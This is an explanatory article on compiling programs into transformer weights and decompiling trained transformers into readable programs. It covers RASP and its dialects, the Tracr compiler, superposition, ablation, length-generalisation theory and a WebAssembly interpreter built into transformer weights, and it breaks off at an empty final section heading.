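# Compiling and decompiling transformers: what small models show about turning learned computation into explicit algorithms

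## What it means to compile and decompile a transformer

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind current language models. What it computes depends on its weights, a large set of numbers. These normally come from training, in which a procedure adjusts them a little at a time until the network's outputs on a large body of examples score well. Compiling a transformer instead produces the weights by translating a program that a person has written. Decompiling one means turning its weights into a readable program with the same behaviour. Researchers have done both with small models that do one narrow task, such as sorting a list or matching brackets. Nobody has decompiled a whole frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and researchers disagree about whether the work on small models will make that possible.

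The vocabulary comes from software, where a programmer writes source code and a compiler turns it into a binary that a machine can run. Training has no source code. The talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* describes it as going straight from an objective to a network. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Mechanistic interpretability studies the internal workings of networks. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared this task to turning a complicated binary back into human-readable source code.

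The main motive for extraction is safety. Engineers can inspect explicit software line by line, prove properties of it, and rebuild one module without changing the rest. Nobody can do these things reliably with a large trained network. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose letting networks discover algorithms and then replacing the networks with equivalent, verified conventional software. They argue that a network's strength is in learning, so it loses its advantage once someone has the algorithm. *Opening the AI black box* (2024), which is about automating the extraction, also has provably safe AI as its long-term goal. *Constructability*, by Segerie and Gédéon, instead proposes having language models write AI systems in plain code, with people reviewing each change. Extraction starts from a network that already works, rather than writing a system from scratch.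 If it succeeded at scale, people could replace networks with software even though networks already dominate AI.

### One input, step by step

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduces a compiler that turns a short program into a working transformer. The program is written in RASP, a small language whose operations mirror what transformer layers can do. In the paper's introductory example, the program takes an input such as "xacx" and reports, at each letter, what fraction of the letters so far are x.

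A transformer works on tokens, which are single letters here and words or pieces of words in a language model. The network looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in one table and a vector for its position in another, then adds the two. The two x's in "xacx" therefore have the same token vector but different sums. Each sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector kept at each position, to which every layer adds its output. In the compiled counting model, this vector has 14 numbers. Twelve hold the input, and the other two start out empty and later hold the quantities that the program computes. In large language models, the vector can have tens of thousands of numbers.

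Attention layers and MLPs then alternate. An MLP transforms the vector at each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function (often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix. In the compiled model, the first attention layer does nothing. The first MLP then fills an empty slot, which the program names is_x, with 1 if the letter at that position is an x and 0 otherwise. Across the four positions, is_x now holds 1, 0, 0, 1.

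So far no information has passed between positions. That is the job of the attention heads, several of which usually work side by side in one layer. At every position a head multiplies the stream by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To decide how much position *i* should take from an earlier position *j*, or from itself, the head multiplies the query at *i* with the key at *j*, number by number, and adds up the products. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that sum to one:

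weight(*i*, *j*) = exp(score(*i*, *j*)) / sum of exp(score(*i*, *k*)) over all positions *k* up to *i*

The head's output at *i* is the average of the values under these weights, passed through one more matrix.

Suppose the last x has the query (2, 0), every x has the key (1, 0), and a and c both have the key (0, 1). The scores from the last position are then 2, 0, 0 and 2. (Real models first divide each score by the square root of the number of entries in the key.) The exponentials are 7.39, 1, 1 and 7.39, which sum to 16.78, so the weights are 0.44, 0.06, 0.06 and 0.44. If the value at each position is is_x, the output is 0.88. This head draws mostly on letters that match the current one, which is useful for some tasks but wrong for counting. If the four scores are equal instead, each weight is a quarter and the output is (1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.5, the right answer. The second attention layer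 of the compiled model computes this equal-weight average.

As a last step, a language model multiplies the final vector at each position by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest score is the model's top prediction for the next token.

Most transformers also apply layer normalisation, which the compiled model leaves out. Before each layer, layer normalisation subtracts the vector's mean, divides by the vector's spread, and then rescales and shifts the result by learned amounts. The division makes the effect of each number depend on all the others, so the computation is harder to write as separate steps. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) replaces layer normalisation with a fixed linear operation, and its method works only on networks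 whose behaviour survives the replacement.

### Weights, circuits and programs

A transformer's weights are already a program in a trivial sense. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares them to a compiled binary, the architecture to the machine that runs it, and the activations (the numbers the network computes on a given input) to the machine's memory. The analogy also explains why code is appealing. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length, so nobody can understand a network by listing what it does on each one, but a few lines of code can specify what it does on all of them.

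The trivial program can be written out explicitly. Huang and colleagues proved that any GPT-2-type transformer with linear layer normalisation has an exact equivalent in D-RASP, a dialect of RASP with softmax attention. Their construction creates a variable for every path that information can take through the layers, and the number of paths grows rapidly with depth. They trained two networks to find the most frequent letter in a string. The exact translation of the one-layer network had 56 lines, and that of the four-layer network had 16,201,616. After they pruned the lines that made no real difference to the output, each program had three lines. So every network of this type has an equivalent program, but nobody can know in advance whether a given network has a short one.

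Much interpretability research looks for circuits, which fall between weights and programs. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that accounts for one behaviour. On "xacx", a circuit for the last answer would consist of the first MLP at positions one to four and an attention head linking those positions to the fourth. An input of seven letters needs a different circuit. The program "average is_x over the letters so far" holds for any length, and it specifies what the head does with the numbers it collects, which neither circuit does. Huang and colleagues make the same point with the task of copying a string in which no letter repeats. The letter that determines the next output could be anywhere, so a circuit has to connect the output to every position, while a program needs a single attention step. The weights also cover every length that the network accepts, but nobody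 can read them.

### Why single numbers mean so little

In a model compiled by Tracr, anyone can look up is_x, because the compiler reserves a separate direction in the residual stream for each variable. Training provides no such layout. Elhage and colleagues point out that if you rotated the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, the network would behave exactly as before. A single number in the vector, such as the seventh, therefore need not mean anything in particular. Researchers look instead for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents as directions, or combinations of many numbers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes an example from Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. One direction became active when the model received a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge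 or text mentioning it in any of several languages. When researchers set this feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form by describing itself as the bridge.

Superposition is the storing of more features than there are dimensions. The features then can't all have directions at right angles to one another, so finding the right rotation is not enough to separate them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the smallest example, which packs two features into one number. Let each feature be 1 when present and 0 when absent, and store h = f₁ − f₂. A positive h means that the first feature is present, and a negative h means that the second is. The scheme fails only when both are present, because h is then zero, just as it is when neither is. If each feature independently occurs in one of every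 hundred inputs, both occur together in one of every ten thousand. Checking the sign is a nonlinear step, and it is essential because the best linear readout misses half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A researcher who tests for a feature with a linear readout could easily conclude that it is not there.

Trained networks learn such arrangements on their own. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were common, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, the networks represented all five as the corners of a pentagon. This overlap causes interference, in which an active feature also produces a weak signal for its neighbours. The researchers were unsure how far these results carry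 over to real models, though space is clearly limited there too. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in the earlier MLPs outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream by about a hundred to one.

Superposition is a serious obstacle to decompilation because a program needs distinct variables. Anyone reverse-engineering a binary has to work out which part of memory holds which quantity, but in a transformer with superposition, several quantities share the same dimensions and interfere with one another. A clean program may therefore only approximate what the network does.

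### Ablation

Researchers use ablation to find out which parts of a network matter. They remove or overwrite a component and compare the model's performance with and without it. Later layers still need a vector as input, so researchers must replace the component's output, usually with zeros, its average output, or its output on another input. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) propose using the constant that harms performance least, so that the measured drop reflects missing information more than the disruption caused by an unusual value.

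The way a head is switched off can change which heads appear important. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Juli Huang (2026) examined existing code for switching off single heads in GPT-2 small. The code zeroed part of the attention layer's output after the layer had mixed the heads together, so it removed part of every head's contribution. After the mistake was corrected, the five most important heads for a copying task were all different from the original five. Even the corrected code set activations to exactly zero, a value they never took in training, so some of the damage may come from giving later layers unusual input.

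Even when an ablation is done correctly, the damage it causes is good evidence that the network uses the ablated part but weak evidence for any particular account of the algorithm. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks from five language models and ablated each one. When the circuits consisted of whole heads and MLPs, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With a second method of choosing the parts, the difference was 5.4 points. Circuits made of individual neurons were far more specific to their task, but they shared few neurons from one example to the next.

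### Four yardsticks for an extracted program

An extracted program must first be faithful, meaning that it matches the network. Huang and colleagues measure this by match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the program and the network give the same output, and they set the threshold for accepting a program at 90 per cent. An input counts as a match only if the two agree at every position scored in training. The program must also reproduce the network's errors, so a flawless sorting program would be an unfaithful account of a network that sorts badly. Match accuracy compares only outputs, so it cannot distinguish between two programs that sort the same lists by different methods. Shi and colleagues therefore rank a substitute that preserves behaviour below an account that correctly predicts the effects of interventions it was not built to fit.

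A match figure means little without its coverage, the range of inputs on which the program and the network agree. Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and required the programs to match them on inputs of up to 150. When they required a match only at the training lengths, they could decompile some networks that they couldn't before. Those programs describe the networks at the lengths where the networks work, but don't explain why the networks fail on longer inputs.

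The 16-million-line translation is faithful on every input but useless to a reader, while a program that always answers "x" is short but unfaithful. Line counts can also understate a program's size, because one line of D-RASP may contain a learned table with an entry for every pair of tokens. That table is small for an alphabet of a few letters, but for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens it would hold 2.5 billion numbers.

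The remaining property is readability, which is whether a person can follow the program and predict what it will do. There is no agreed measure of it. Huang and colleagues replace learned tables with named operations, such as "select the positions where the key equals the query", wherever the program still matches the model afterward. In the program they extracted from a sorting network, they could not replace one step with any operation in their library. They ran that step on a dozen sample inputs and concluded from the outputs that it picks the largest entry.

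## RASP and the programs a transformer can express

Ordinary programming languages are a poor fit for programs extracted from transformers. A Python program can loop until a condition holds, but a transformer runs a fixed number of layers, once each. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads input one token at a time, have a natural counterpart in finite automata, machines that step between a fixed set of states. Transformers had no such counterpart until *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) proposed RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language.

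A RASP program works with sequences that have one entry per input position, and with tables of true/false values that have one row and one column per position. It starts with `tokens`, the input sequence, and `indices`, a sequence that numbers the positions from 0. An elementwise operation computes each entry of a new sequence from the entries at the same position in existing sequences, for example by adding or comparing them. In a transformer, an MLP performs these operations.

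Two operations, `select` and `aggregate`, move information between positions. `select` takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a comparison such as "equals" or "less than". It returns a table, called a selector, which is true in row *i* and column *j* if the key at *j* and the query at *i* satisfy the comparison. For each row, `aggregate` then averages the values in the columns marked true. Together, the two operations correspond to an attention head, except that each position is either selected or not, and all selected positions get equal weight. `selector_width` counts the true entries in each row and is shorthand for a combination of other operations.

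The program determines the size of the matching transformer. Each `aggregate` needs an attention head in a later layer than everything it depends on, but two `aggregate` operations in the same layer can share a head if they use the same selector. Elementwise operations go into the first MLP where their inputs are available. Weiss and colleagues gave this outline but not the weights, which later compilers such as Tracr generate.

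### Counting and reversing by hand

The program for counting how often each token occurs has two lines:

```
same  = select(tokens, tokens, ==)
count = selector_width(same)
```

On "aab", each "a" selects both "a"s and the "b" selects only itself, so the counts are 2, 2, 1. But an attention head averages the values at the positions it selects, and the average of ones is 1 however many positions it selects. RASP solves this with a start marker, an extra token at position 0. Each position selects its matches and the marker, and the head averages a sequence that is 1 at the marker and 0 elsewhere. The result is one divided by the number of selected positions, including the marker, which an MLP can invert.

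| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start marker | a | a | b |
| Selected positions | 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Average | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Inverse, minus 1 for the marker | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

This takes one layer with one head. Without a marker, position 0 holds an ordinary letter, and a second head is needed to check whether that letter was a match. Weiss and colleagues suggest that some of the heads in the language model BERT that often attend to separator tokens may be counting. Other researchers had noticed this attention pattern and guessed that the heads were idle.

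Reversal needs each position to read from the opposite end:

```
opposite = length - indices - 1
flip     = select(indices, opposite, ==)
reverse  = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

For "aab" the length is 3, so `opposite` is 2, 1, 0. Position 0 selects position 2, position 1 selects itself and position 2 selects position 0, which gives "baa". To compute the length, a head in the first layer attends equally to all positions and averages a sequence that is 1 at position 0 and 0 elsewhere. The MLP then inverts the average, 1/3, to get 3. A head in the second layer does the reversal, so the program takes two layers with one head each. Position 0 reads from a later position, which is possible because the original RASP describes transformers whose heads attend in both directions. Heads in language models attend only to the current and earlier positions, and the later dialects in this section have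 the same restriction.

### Programs compared with trained networks

Weiss and colleagues wrote programs for eight tasks and trained four transformers of the predicted size on each, using strings of up to 100 tokens. The best network exceeded 99.5 per cent accuracy on seven of the tasks and reached 96 per cent on the eighth, listing tokens by frequency. They then trained smaller networks to test whether the predicted size was necessary. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for the six tasks where they could remove a layer.

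| Task | Predicted layers, heads per layer | Predicted size | One layer fewer | One layer fewer, twice the heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing | 2, 1 | 99.9 | 23.1 | 41.2 |
| Counting the distinct tokens that share a frequency | 2, 2 | 99.0 | 40.5 | 83.5 |
| Listing tokens by frequency | 3, 2 | 93.9 | 84.0 | 90.2 |
| Matching one kind of bracket | 2, 1 | 99.3 | 96.9 | 96.4 |
| Matching two kinds of bracket | 3, 1 | 99.7 | 98.8 | 94.1 |
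| Sorting | 2, 1 | 99.8 | 99.0 | 99.9 |

A RASP program shows that a transformer of a certain size is enough for a task, but a smaller one might also work. In the RASP program for sorting, each token counts how many tokens are smaller than itself, and a second layer moves it to that position. Networks trained to sort needed only one layer, and they spread their attention almost evenly over the input. Weiss and colleagues concluded that these networks had learned a form of bucket sort. With a fixed alphabet, a single head can count how often each letter occurs, and each position can then work out from the counts which letter belongs there.

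The researchers also compared the networks' attention patterns with those of the programs. Only the network that counted tokens with a start marker matched its program fully. The reversal network matched partially. Its second-layer head behaved exactly like `flip`, but its first-layer head attended more to the last position instead of equally to all of them. The length was apparently computed another way, perhaps from the last index.

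Training can also steer a network towards a chosen program. On three of the harder tasks, including sorting, Weiss and colleagues added a penalty for attention that differed from the program's selectors. The networks reached at least 99 per cent accuracy, with attention patterns that resembled the program's. So a transformer can implement these programs even when ordinary training leads it to a different solution.

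A correct RASP program for copying or reversing a string works at every length, but ordinary training may not produce such a general solution. In *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024) trained small networks to copy strings of a's and b's, swap the two letters, or reverse the string. In one set of runs, the training strings were 31 to 40 letters long, and the networks were nearly perfect within that range but failed as soon as the strings got longer. When copying or swapping, they typically began correctly but stopped too early. The reversal failures are weaker evidence because those networks had only one layer and the RASP program needs two. This caveat does not apply to copying and swapping, which need no attention in RASP.

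### RASP-L and the length-generalisation conjecture

Length generalisation means staying correct on inputs longer than any seen in training. *What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2024) tries to predict when transformers achieve it. The original RASP is too permissive for that purpose because it allows elementwise functions of any complexity and arbitrary arithmetic on positions, such as halving an index. A transformer may be able to represent such steps, but it rarely learns them in a form that works on longer inputs.

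Their dialect, RASP-L (the L is for "learnable"), removes these steps. Every value other than a position is an 8-bit whole number, so an MLP can memorise any elementwise function as a small table. A program can compare the order of two positions, or step to the next or previous one, but it can do no other arithmetic on them. Similar limits apply to `selector_width`, since a program could otherwise recover the index by counting all the positions so far.

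The conjecture is that a transformer that is nearly perfect at its training lengths is likely to generalise to longer inputs if three conditions hold. A single transformer must be able to solve the task at every length, that solution must have a short RASP-L program, and the training data must be varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on that data.

Zhou and colleagues first tested three tasks that have simple RASP-L programs. When counting from one number up to another, networks trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers were almost perfect at 100. When finding the most frequent symbol in a string, networks trained on at most 10 symbols still had a median accuracy of 50 per cent at length 60. When copying strings without repeated tokens, networks generalised perfectly from length 40 to 50.

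They found no simple RASP-L program for adding numbers, for parity (deciding whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s), or for copying strings with repeated tokens. A network can copy a string without repeats by finding the current token in the original and outputting the one after it. With repeats, the current token occurs in several places, and only exact arithmetic on positions can pick out the right one. On all three tasks, networks failed to generalise to longer inputs. For addition and parity, accuracy on these inputs was about zero in all 20 runs at every training length.

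Researchers already knew that transformers struggled with addition and parity, so a theory's fit with those failures is weak evidence for it. Changes to the tasks provide better evidence. For parity, Zhou and colleagues labelled each bit and had the network write down the running answer after every 1, which turns one hard step into many easy ones. With training lengths of 45, every run was perfect at length 50. For addition, they labelled the digits and had the network write the answer backwards, so that each carry depended only on what it had just written. When the training numbers had more than 40 digits, most runs correctly added 50-digit numbers with the longest possible chains of carries. Writing the answer forwards requires a much longer program, and networks that did so failed on these sums until the training data included a wider variety of carries.

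The theory also predicted a case in which writing out intermediate steps would make networks generalise worse. Zhou and colleagues had networks list every symbol's count, in ascending order, before naming the most frequent symbol. This takes a more complicated RASP-L program than answering directly, although the list looks helpful to a person, and the networks that wrote it did generalise worse than those that answered directly.

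The conjecture is still informal. It doesn't predict how far a network will generalise, and there is probably no practical way to find the shortest RASP-L program for a given training set. Failing to find a program by hand also doesn't prove that none exists.

### C-RASP and a proof for an idealised learner

Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced C-RASP, or counting RASP, in 2024. Its programs use only true-or-false properties of positions and counts of the positions so far that have a given property. They can add, subtract and compare counts, but they have no general `select` for matching keys with queries. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) states that C-RASP recognises exactly the same sets of strings as transformers that round their numbers to a fixed precision everywhere except inside attention.

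Yang and colleagues illustrate the language with bracket matching, where a opens a bracket and b closes one. The program counts both letters and marks a violation wherever the b's outnumber the a's. It accepts the string if the final counts are equal and there were no violations. On "abba" it does this:

| Letter | a | b | b | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a's so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| b's so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
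| Violation | no | no | yes | no |
| Violations so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The final counts are equal, but the third letter closes a bracket that nobody opened, so the program rejects the string.

C-RASP is precisely defined and closely linked to formal logic, so researchers can prove that no C-RASP program can solve some tasks. Huang, Yang and colleagues used C-RASP to turn the conjecture into a theorem in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024). They extended C-RASP so that programs can also refer to nearby positions and to repeating patterns of positions, such as every second one.

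The theorem is about an idealised learner that, for each length *n*, considers every transformer that is right on all inputs of up to *n*/2 tokens and picks one whose complexity score is close to the lowest possible. The score rises with the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision and the size of the weights, and it penalises attention between distant positions that depends on position alone. If the task has a program in the extended C-RASP, then from some *n* onwards the chosen transformer is right on all inputs of up to *n* tokens. This happens because the score stays bounded as *n* grows, so the learner chooses among only finitely many algorithms. Each wrong algorithm fails on some input, and the learner rules it out once *n*/2 reaches that input's length.

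Huang, Yang and colleagues showed that some tasks lie outside the class by splitting the input in half. In any transformer the theorem covers, long-distance attention can depend only on which of a fixed number of kinds a token belongs to. Computation on the second half can therefore use only one summary of the first half for each kind, and the total size of these summaries grows only with the logarithm of the input length. Reproducing an arbitrary string takes far more information, so no program in the class can copy strings that may contain repeated tokens. The same argument rules out adding long numbers, and a separate proof from logic rules out parity.

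They then trained real networks on 8 algorithmic tasks and 17 sets of strings from an earlier benchmark. They trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens, chose the training settings by performance at lengths up to 100, and measured generalisation at lengths 101 to 150. They had found C-RASP programs for 13 of the 17 sets and proved that the other four have none. The networks generalised on the 13 and failed on the other four. One of the four contains the strings of a's, b's and e's in which the last letter other than e is a b. An automaton with two states can recognise this set, and recurrent networks had done well on the whole benchmark. Simplicity therefore depends on the architecture, and C-RASP predicted the results much better than standard measures of complexity did.

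Unlike the idealised learner, real training uses only a sample of the possible inputs and may not find the least complex solution. C-RASP has nevertheless become the standard formalism for studying transformers of the kind used in language models, according to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026). That paper's guarantees, which are for an extension called C\*-RASP, also depend on an idealised learner.

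### How long the training strings must be

The theorem guarantees success "from some *n* onwards" but doesn't specify *n*. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) gives bounds on *n* for small cases. For one-layer C-RASP programs, the necessary length grows at most with the square of the largest constant in the program. For a restricted class of two-layer programs, it can grow exponentially with the number of heads.

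Yang and colleagues proved that such bounds don't extend to C-RASP as a whole. Even for programs with two layers, no computable formula gives a sufficient training length from the program's size. For any polynomial equation in whole numbers, they construct a C-RASP program that accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution. The number of times each letter appears in the string encodes the solution. In their example, the equation x⁴ + y⁴ + z⁴ = w⁴ has the solution 95,800, 217,519, 414,560 and 422,481. A string that encodes it has more than a million letters, and no short string encodes any solution in positive numbers. A learner that sees only short strings therefore can't tell this program from one that rejects everything. If a computable bound existed, an algorithm could decide whether any given equation of this kind has a solution by checking all strings up to the bound,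 but Yuri Matiyasevich proved that no algorithm can decide this.

It follows that no general procedure can decide whether two C-RASP programs accept the same strings. Even if decompilation produces a readable program, an engineer has no method guaranteed to determine whether it agrees with a specification on every input, although a proof may be easy for a particular short program.

If programs can count only up to fixed thresholds, training strings of length exponential in the program's size are always enough, and sometimes necessary. This fragment, C-RASP₊, corresponds to transformers that also round their numbers inside attention. For example, the program "exactly one million a's" is short, because the number takes only 20 binary digits to write, but the one string it accepts has a million letters.

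Yang and colleagues suggest that such results may explain why generalisation in experiments is always partial. Networks stay accurate at three times the training length, or sometimes ten, and then deteriorate. But the bounds describe the worst program of a given size, so they don't show that an easy task needs such long strings. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls the C-RASP framework the most predictive one available, though it notes that the missing bound leads to paradoxes. Its own bound is polynomial when string length is measured after compressing repeated blocks, so a million a's count as a short string. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) argues that C-RASP is too broad a target. It proves bounds for fixed-precision transformers with many layers, and leaves open whether some larger class short of full C-RASP also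 has usable bounds.

### Predicting behaviour without identifying the algorithm

Zhou and colleagues call their conjecture "phenomenological", meaning that it predicts which tasks will generalise but makes no strong claim about the function inside the network. They still looked for signs of the expected program in the networks that count upwards, by feeding them random sequences of numbers, unlike anything in training, and checking each step of the algorithm separately. The networks almost always began with the right number and added one to the previous number. Those trained on shorter sequences often failed to stop at the right number, or stopped too soon, which probably explains why they generalised badly.

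These results fit the program, but like match accuracy, they concern only outputs. The sorting networks show that training can find a different algorithm. A RASP program proves that some set of weights could do a task, and a short program in RASP-L or C-RASP is also good evidence that training will find a solution that works on longer inputs. But neither shows which algorithm a particular trained network runs. Finding that out requires evidence from inside the network, and a method for gathering it is easiest to check on a network whose program is already known.

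## Compilers that turn programs into transformer weights

Lindner and colleagues built Tracr to give researchers test networks whose algorithms they know in advance. The researchers can then compare the results of an interpretability method with the RASP program the network was compiled from.

### From program to weights

The program that computes the running fraction of x's has three lines:

```
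is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

Tracr first turns the program into a graph. Each operation is a node with arrows to the operations that use its result, and the inputs `tokens` and `indices` are the starting points.

The compiler then works out which values each node could take, which is possible because the programmer fixes the vocabulary and the maximum input length in advance. With at most four letters, for example, `frac_prevs` can only be 0, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 or 1. The drawback is that the compiled network works only on inputs up to the chosen maximum length.

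Next, Tracr gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream. A categorical variable, such as the current letter, gets one direction per possible value, with a 1 in the direction of the actual value and 0 in the rest. A numerical variable gets a single direction that holds the number. Tracr reserves these directions in every layer, even the layers that don't use the variable. In the example, the 12 input directions hold the letters, the positions and a constant 1.

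Tracr translates each operation separately. The MLP for an elementwise operation is a lookup table if the input and output are categorical. If they are numerical, the MLP's first matrix sorts the input into narrow ranges and its second matrix assigns an output to each range.

In the attention head for a `select` and its `aggregate`, keys and queries must be categorical, so multiplying a query, a matrix and a key picks out one entry of the matrix. The compiler can therefore copy the selector into the matrix, with a 1 for every pair of values that satisfies the comparison and a 0 for every other pair. Softmax would still give unselected positions some attention, so Tracr multiplies all scores by 100, which makes a selected position outweigh an unselected one by a factor of e¹⁰⁰. RASP allows a row of the selector to be empty, but softmax weights must sum to one, so the start marker can get a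 score of one half before scaling to serve as the fallback.

The compiler then assigns each piece to a layer based on the longest chain of operations leading to it, and merges layers whose pieces can run in parallel. The resulting network is always correct but not always as small as possible. In the example, the head for `frac_prevs` has to come after the MLP for `is_x`. Each transformer block starts with attention and ends with an MLP, so the first attention layer and the last MLP stay empty.

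Up to this point Tracr works in Craft, an intermediate language in which every direction has a name, much as assembly language sits between source code and a binary. The last step converts Craft into the query, key, value and output matrices of a standard transformer without layer normalisation. On "xacx", the finished network computes the following values (the table leaves out the start marker):

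| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | x | a | c | x |
| `is_x`, from the first MLP | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions that `prevs` selects | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| `frac_prevs`, from the second attention layer | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Lindner and colleagues compiled programs for all the tasks in the original RASP paper, but they had to rewrite a few because Tracr doesn't accept selectors joined by "and" or "or". The main problem is "or". Adding the scores of two selectors gives 2 where both are true, 1 where only one is, and 0 elsewhere. This works for "and", because after scaling nearly all the attention goes to the 2s. But "or" requires the 1s to get as much attention as the 2s, and they get almost none. Lindner and colleagues proved that when the selectors depend on separate variables, no other choice of matrix fixes this except in special cases. Their sorting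 program therefore handles repeated numbers by adding to each number a tiny amount that grows with its position, so that no two are equal.

Compilation can also discard part of the source code. *TracrBench* (2024), which uses language models to write RASP programs for test networks, includes a program that marks prime numbers. The program is one elementwise operation that calls an ordinary Python function. Tracr turns that function into a lookup table of which numbers in the vocabulary are prime, so no decompiler could recover from the weights how the function tests for primes.

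### What happens when a compiled network is compressed

Tracr's compiled networks use separate directions, unlike trained networks, whose directions overlap. To study how superposition affects a multi-step algorithm, Lindner and colleagues forced compiled networks into a smaller residual stream. They added one matrix that compresses what each layer writes to the stream and expands the stream when a layer reads from it. They trained only this matrix, so that the compressed network would match the original's final output and the output of every layer.

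The running-fraction network could be compressed from 14 dimensions to 6 without losing accuracy, but it did worse below 6. Because the compiler had labelled every direction, the researchers could see what the matrix did with each one. At eight dimensions, the variables the task needs, `is_x` (whether the letter is x) and `frac_prevs` (the running fraction), mostly had their own dimensions. The directions for a, b and c disappeared. The position directions overlapped, which does little harm because only one of them is active at a time. This agrees with the earlier toy models of superposition. A new finding was that `is_x` and the input direction for the letter x partly overlapped, apparently because they carry the same information.

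The compressed sorting network matched its original less closely. It still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals, where 1 would mean that they pointed the same way. The discrepancy came from the variable that holds each token's target position. Tracr had stored it with one direction per position, and the compressed network seemed to store it as a single number. Training had changed this representation even though nearly all the network's weights were frozen and the training penalised such changes, so the original program no longer described the network exactly.

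Lindner and colleagues list other ways compiled models differ from real ones. A RASP program returns a definite answer, while a language model returns probabilities, and many circuits in language models only make some tokens more or less likely. RASP attention is also all or nothing. The researchers think a better compiler could overcome many of these limits, but expect that nobody will ever compile a full language model with Tracr. They regard success on compiled models as a minimum requirement for an interpretability method.

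### Loops and a computer in the weights

RASP programs have no loops. Giannou, Rajput and colleagues, in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, added looping by repeatedly running a transformer with fixed weights, whose input holds both instructions and memory. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024), in *ALTA*, added loops to the programming language. Their compiler can produce Universal Transformers, which apply the same layer repeatedly.

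Shaw and colleagues used ALTA to construct transformers that compute parity and add numbers without writing out intermediate steps, using methods that don't depend on the input's length. Trained networks failed to generalise on either task in the RASP-L experiments, so suitable weights can exist even when training doesn't find them.

*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) gives direct evidence of that gap. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues used ALTA to build a transformer that emulates a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that can run any program. They also defined a training objective that favours networks with short descriptions. On one algorithmic task, the objective favoured a simple solution they had built by hand, but standard training methods starting from random weights never found a solution that simple.

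*Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026), a post that the company Percepta published on 11 March 2026, describes a transformer with an interpreter for WebAssembly in its weights. Programmers can compile C code into WebAssembly, which is a low-level instruction set. Tracr needs a new network for each program, but this transformer keeps the same weights and takes the program as input tokens. For example, the input for adding 3 and 5 contains instructions to push 3 onto a stack, push 5, add, and output the result. The transformer then writes an execution trace token by token, including the values 3, 5 and 8 and changes in the stack's size. Each instruction takes at most five tokens.

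A transformer can't overwrite earlier tokens, so it has to find the current contents of memory by looking back through the trace. Tzamos does this with heads whose keys and queries have two numbers each. A value stored at address *j* gets the key (2*j*, −*j*²), and a lookup of address *i* uses the query (*i*, 1). The score, 2*ij* − *j*², is highest when *j* equals *i*. For a lookup of address 3, addresses 2, 3 and 4 score 8, 9 and 8. The head takes the value with the highest score instead of a softmax average of all the values. Other heads keep running totals, such as the depth of the stack, by averaging all past changes and multiplying by the number of tokens so far.

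Two-number keys are also points in a plane, and the highest-scoring key always lies on the outer boundary of the set. A suitable data structure can find that key without checking every one, so lookup time grows only with the logarithm of the trace's length. Tzamos reports speeds of more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor, and a correct solution to a famously hard Sudoku in under three minutes.

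The example network has seven layers and a residual stream of 36 numbers, and it cannot use language. The post is unclear about where the network's weights came from, since it refers both to an interpreter that the model "learns" and to compilation machinery that generated the weights. This matters because the post claims that execution is correct whenever the compiled program is, which a correct construction would guarantee but training would not.

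### Programs inside pretrained language models

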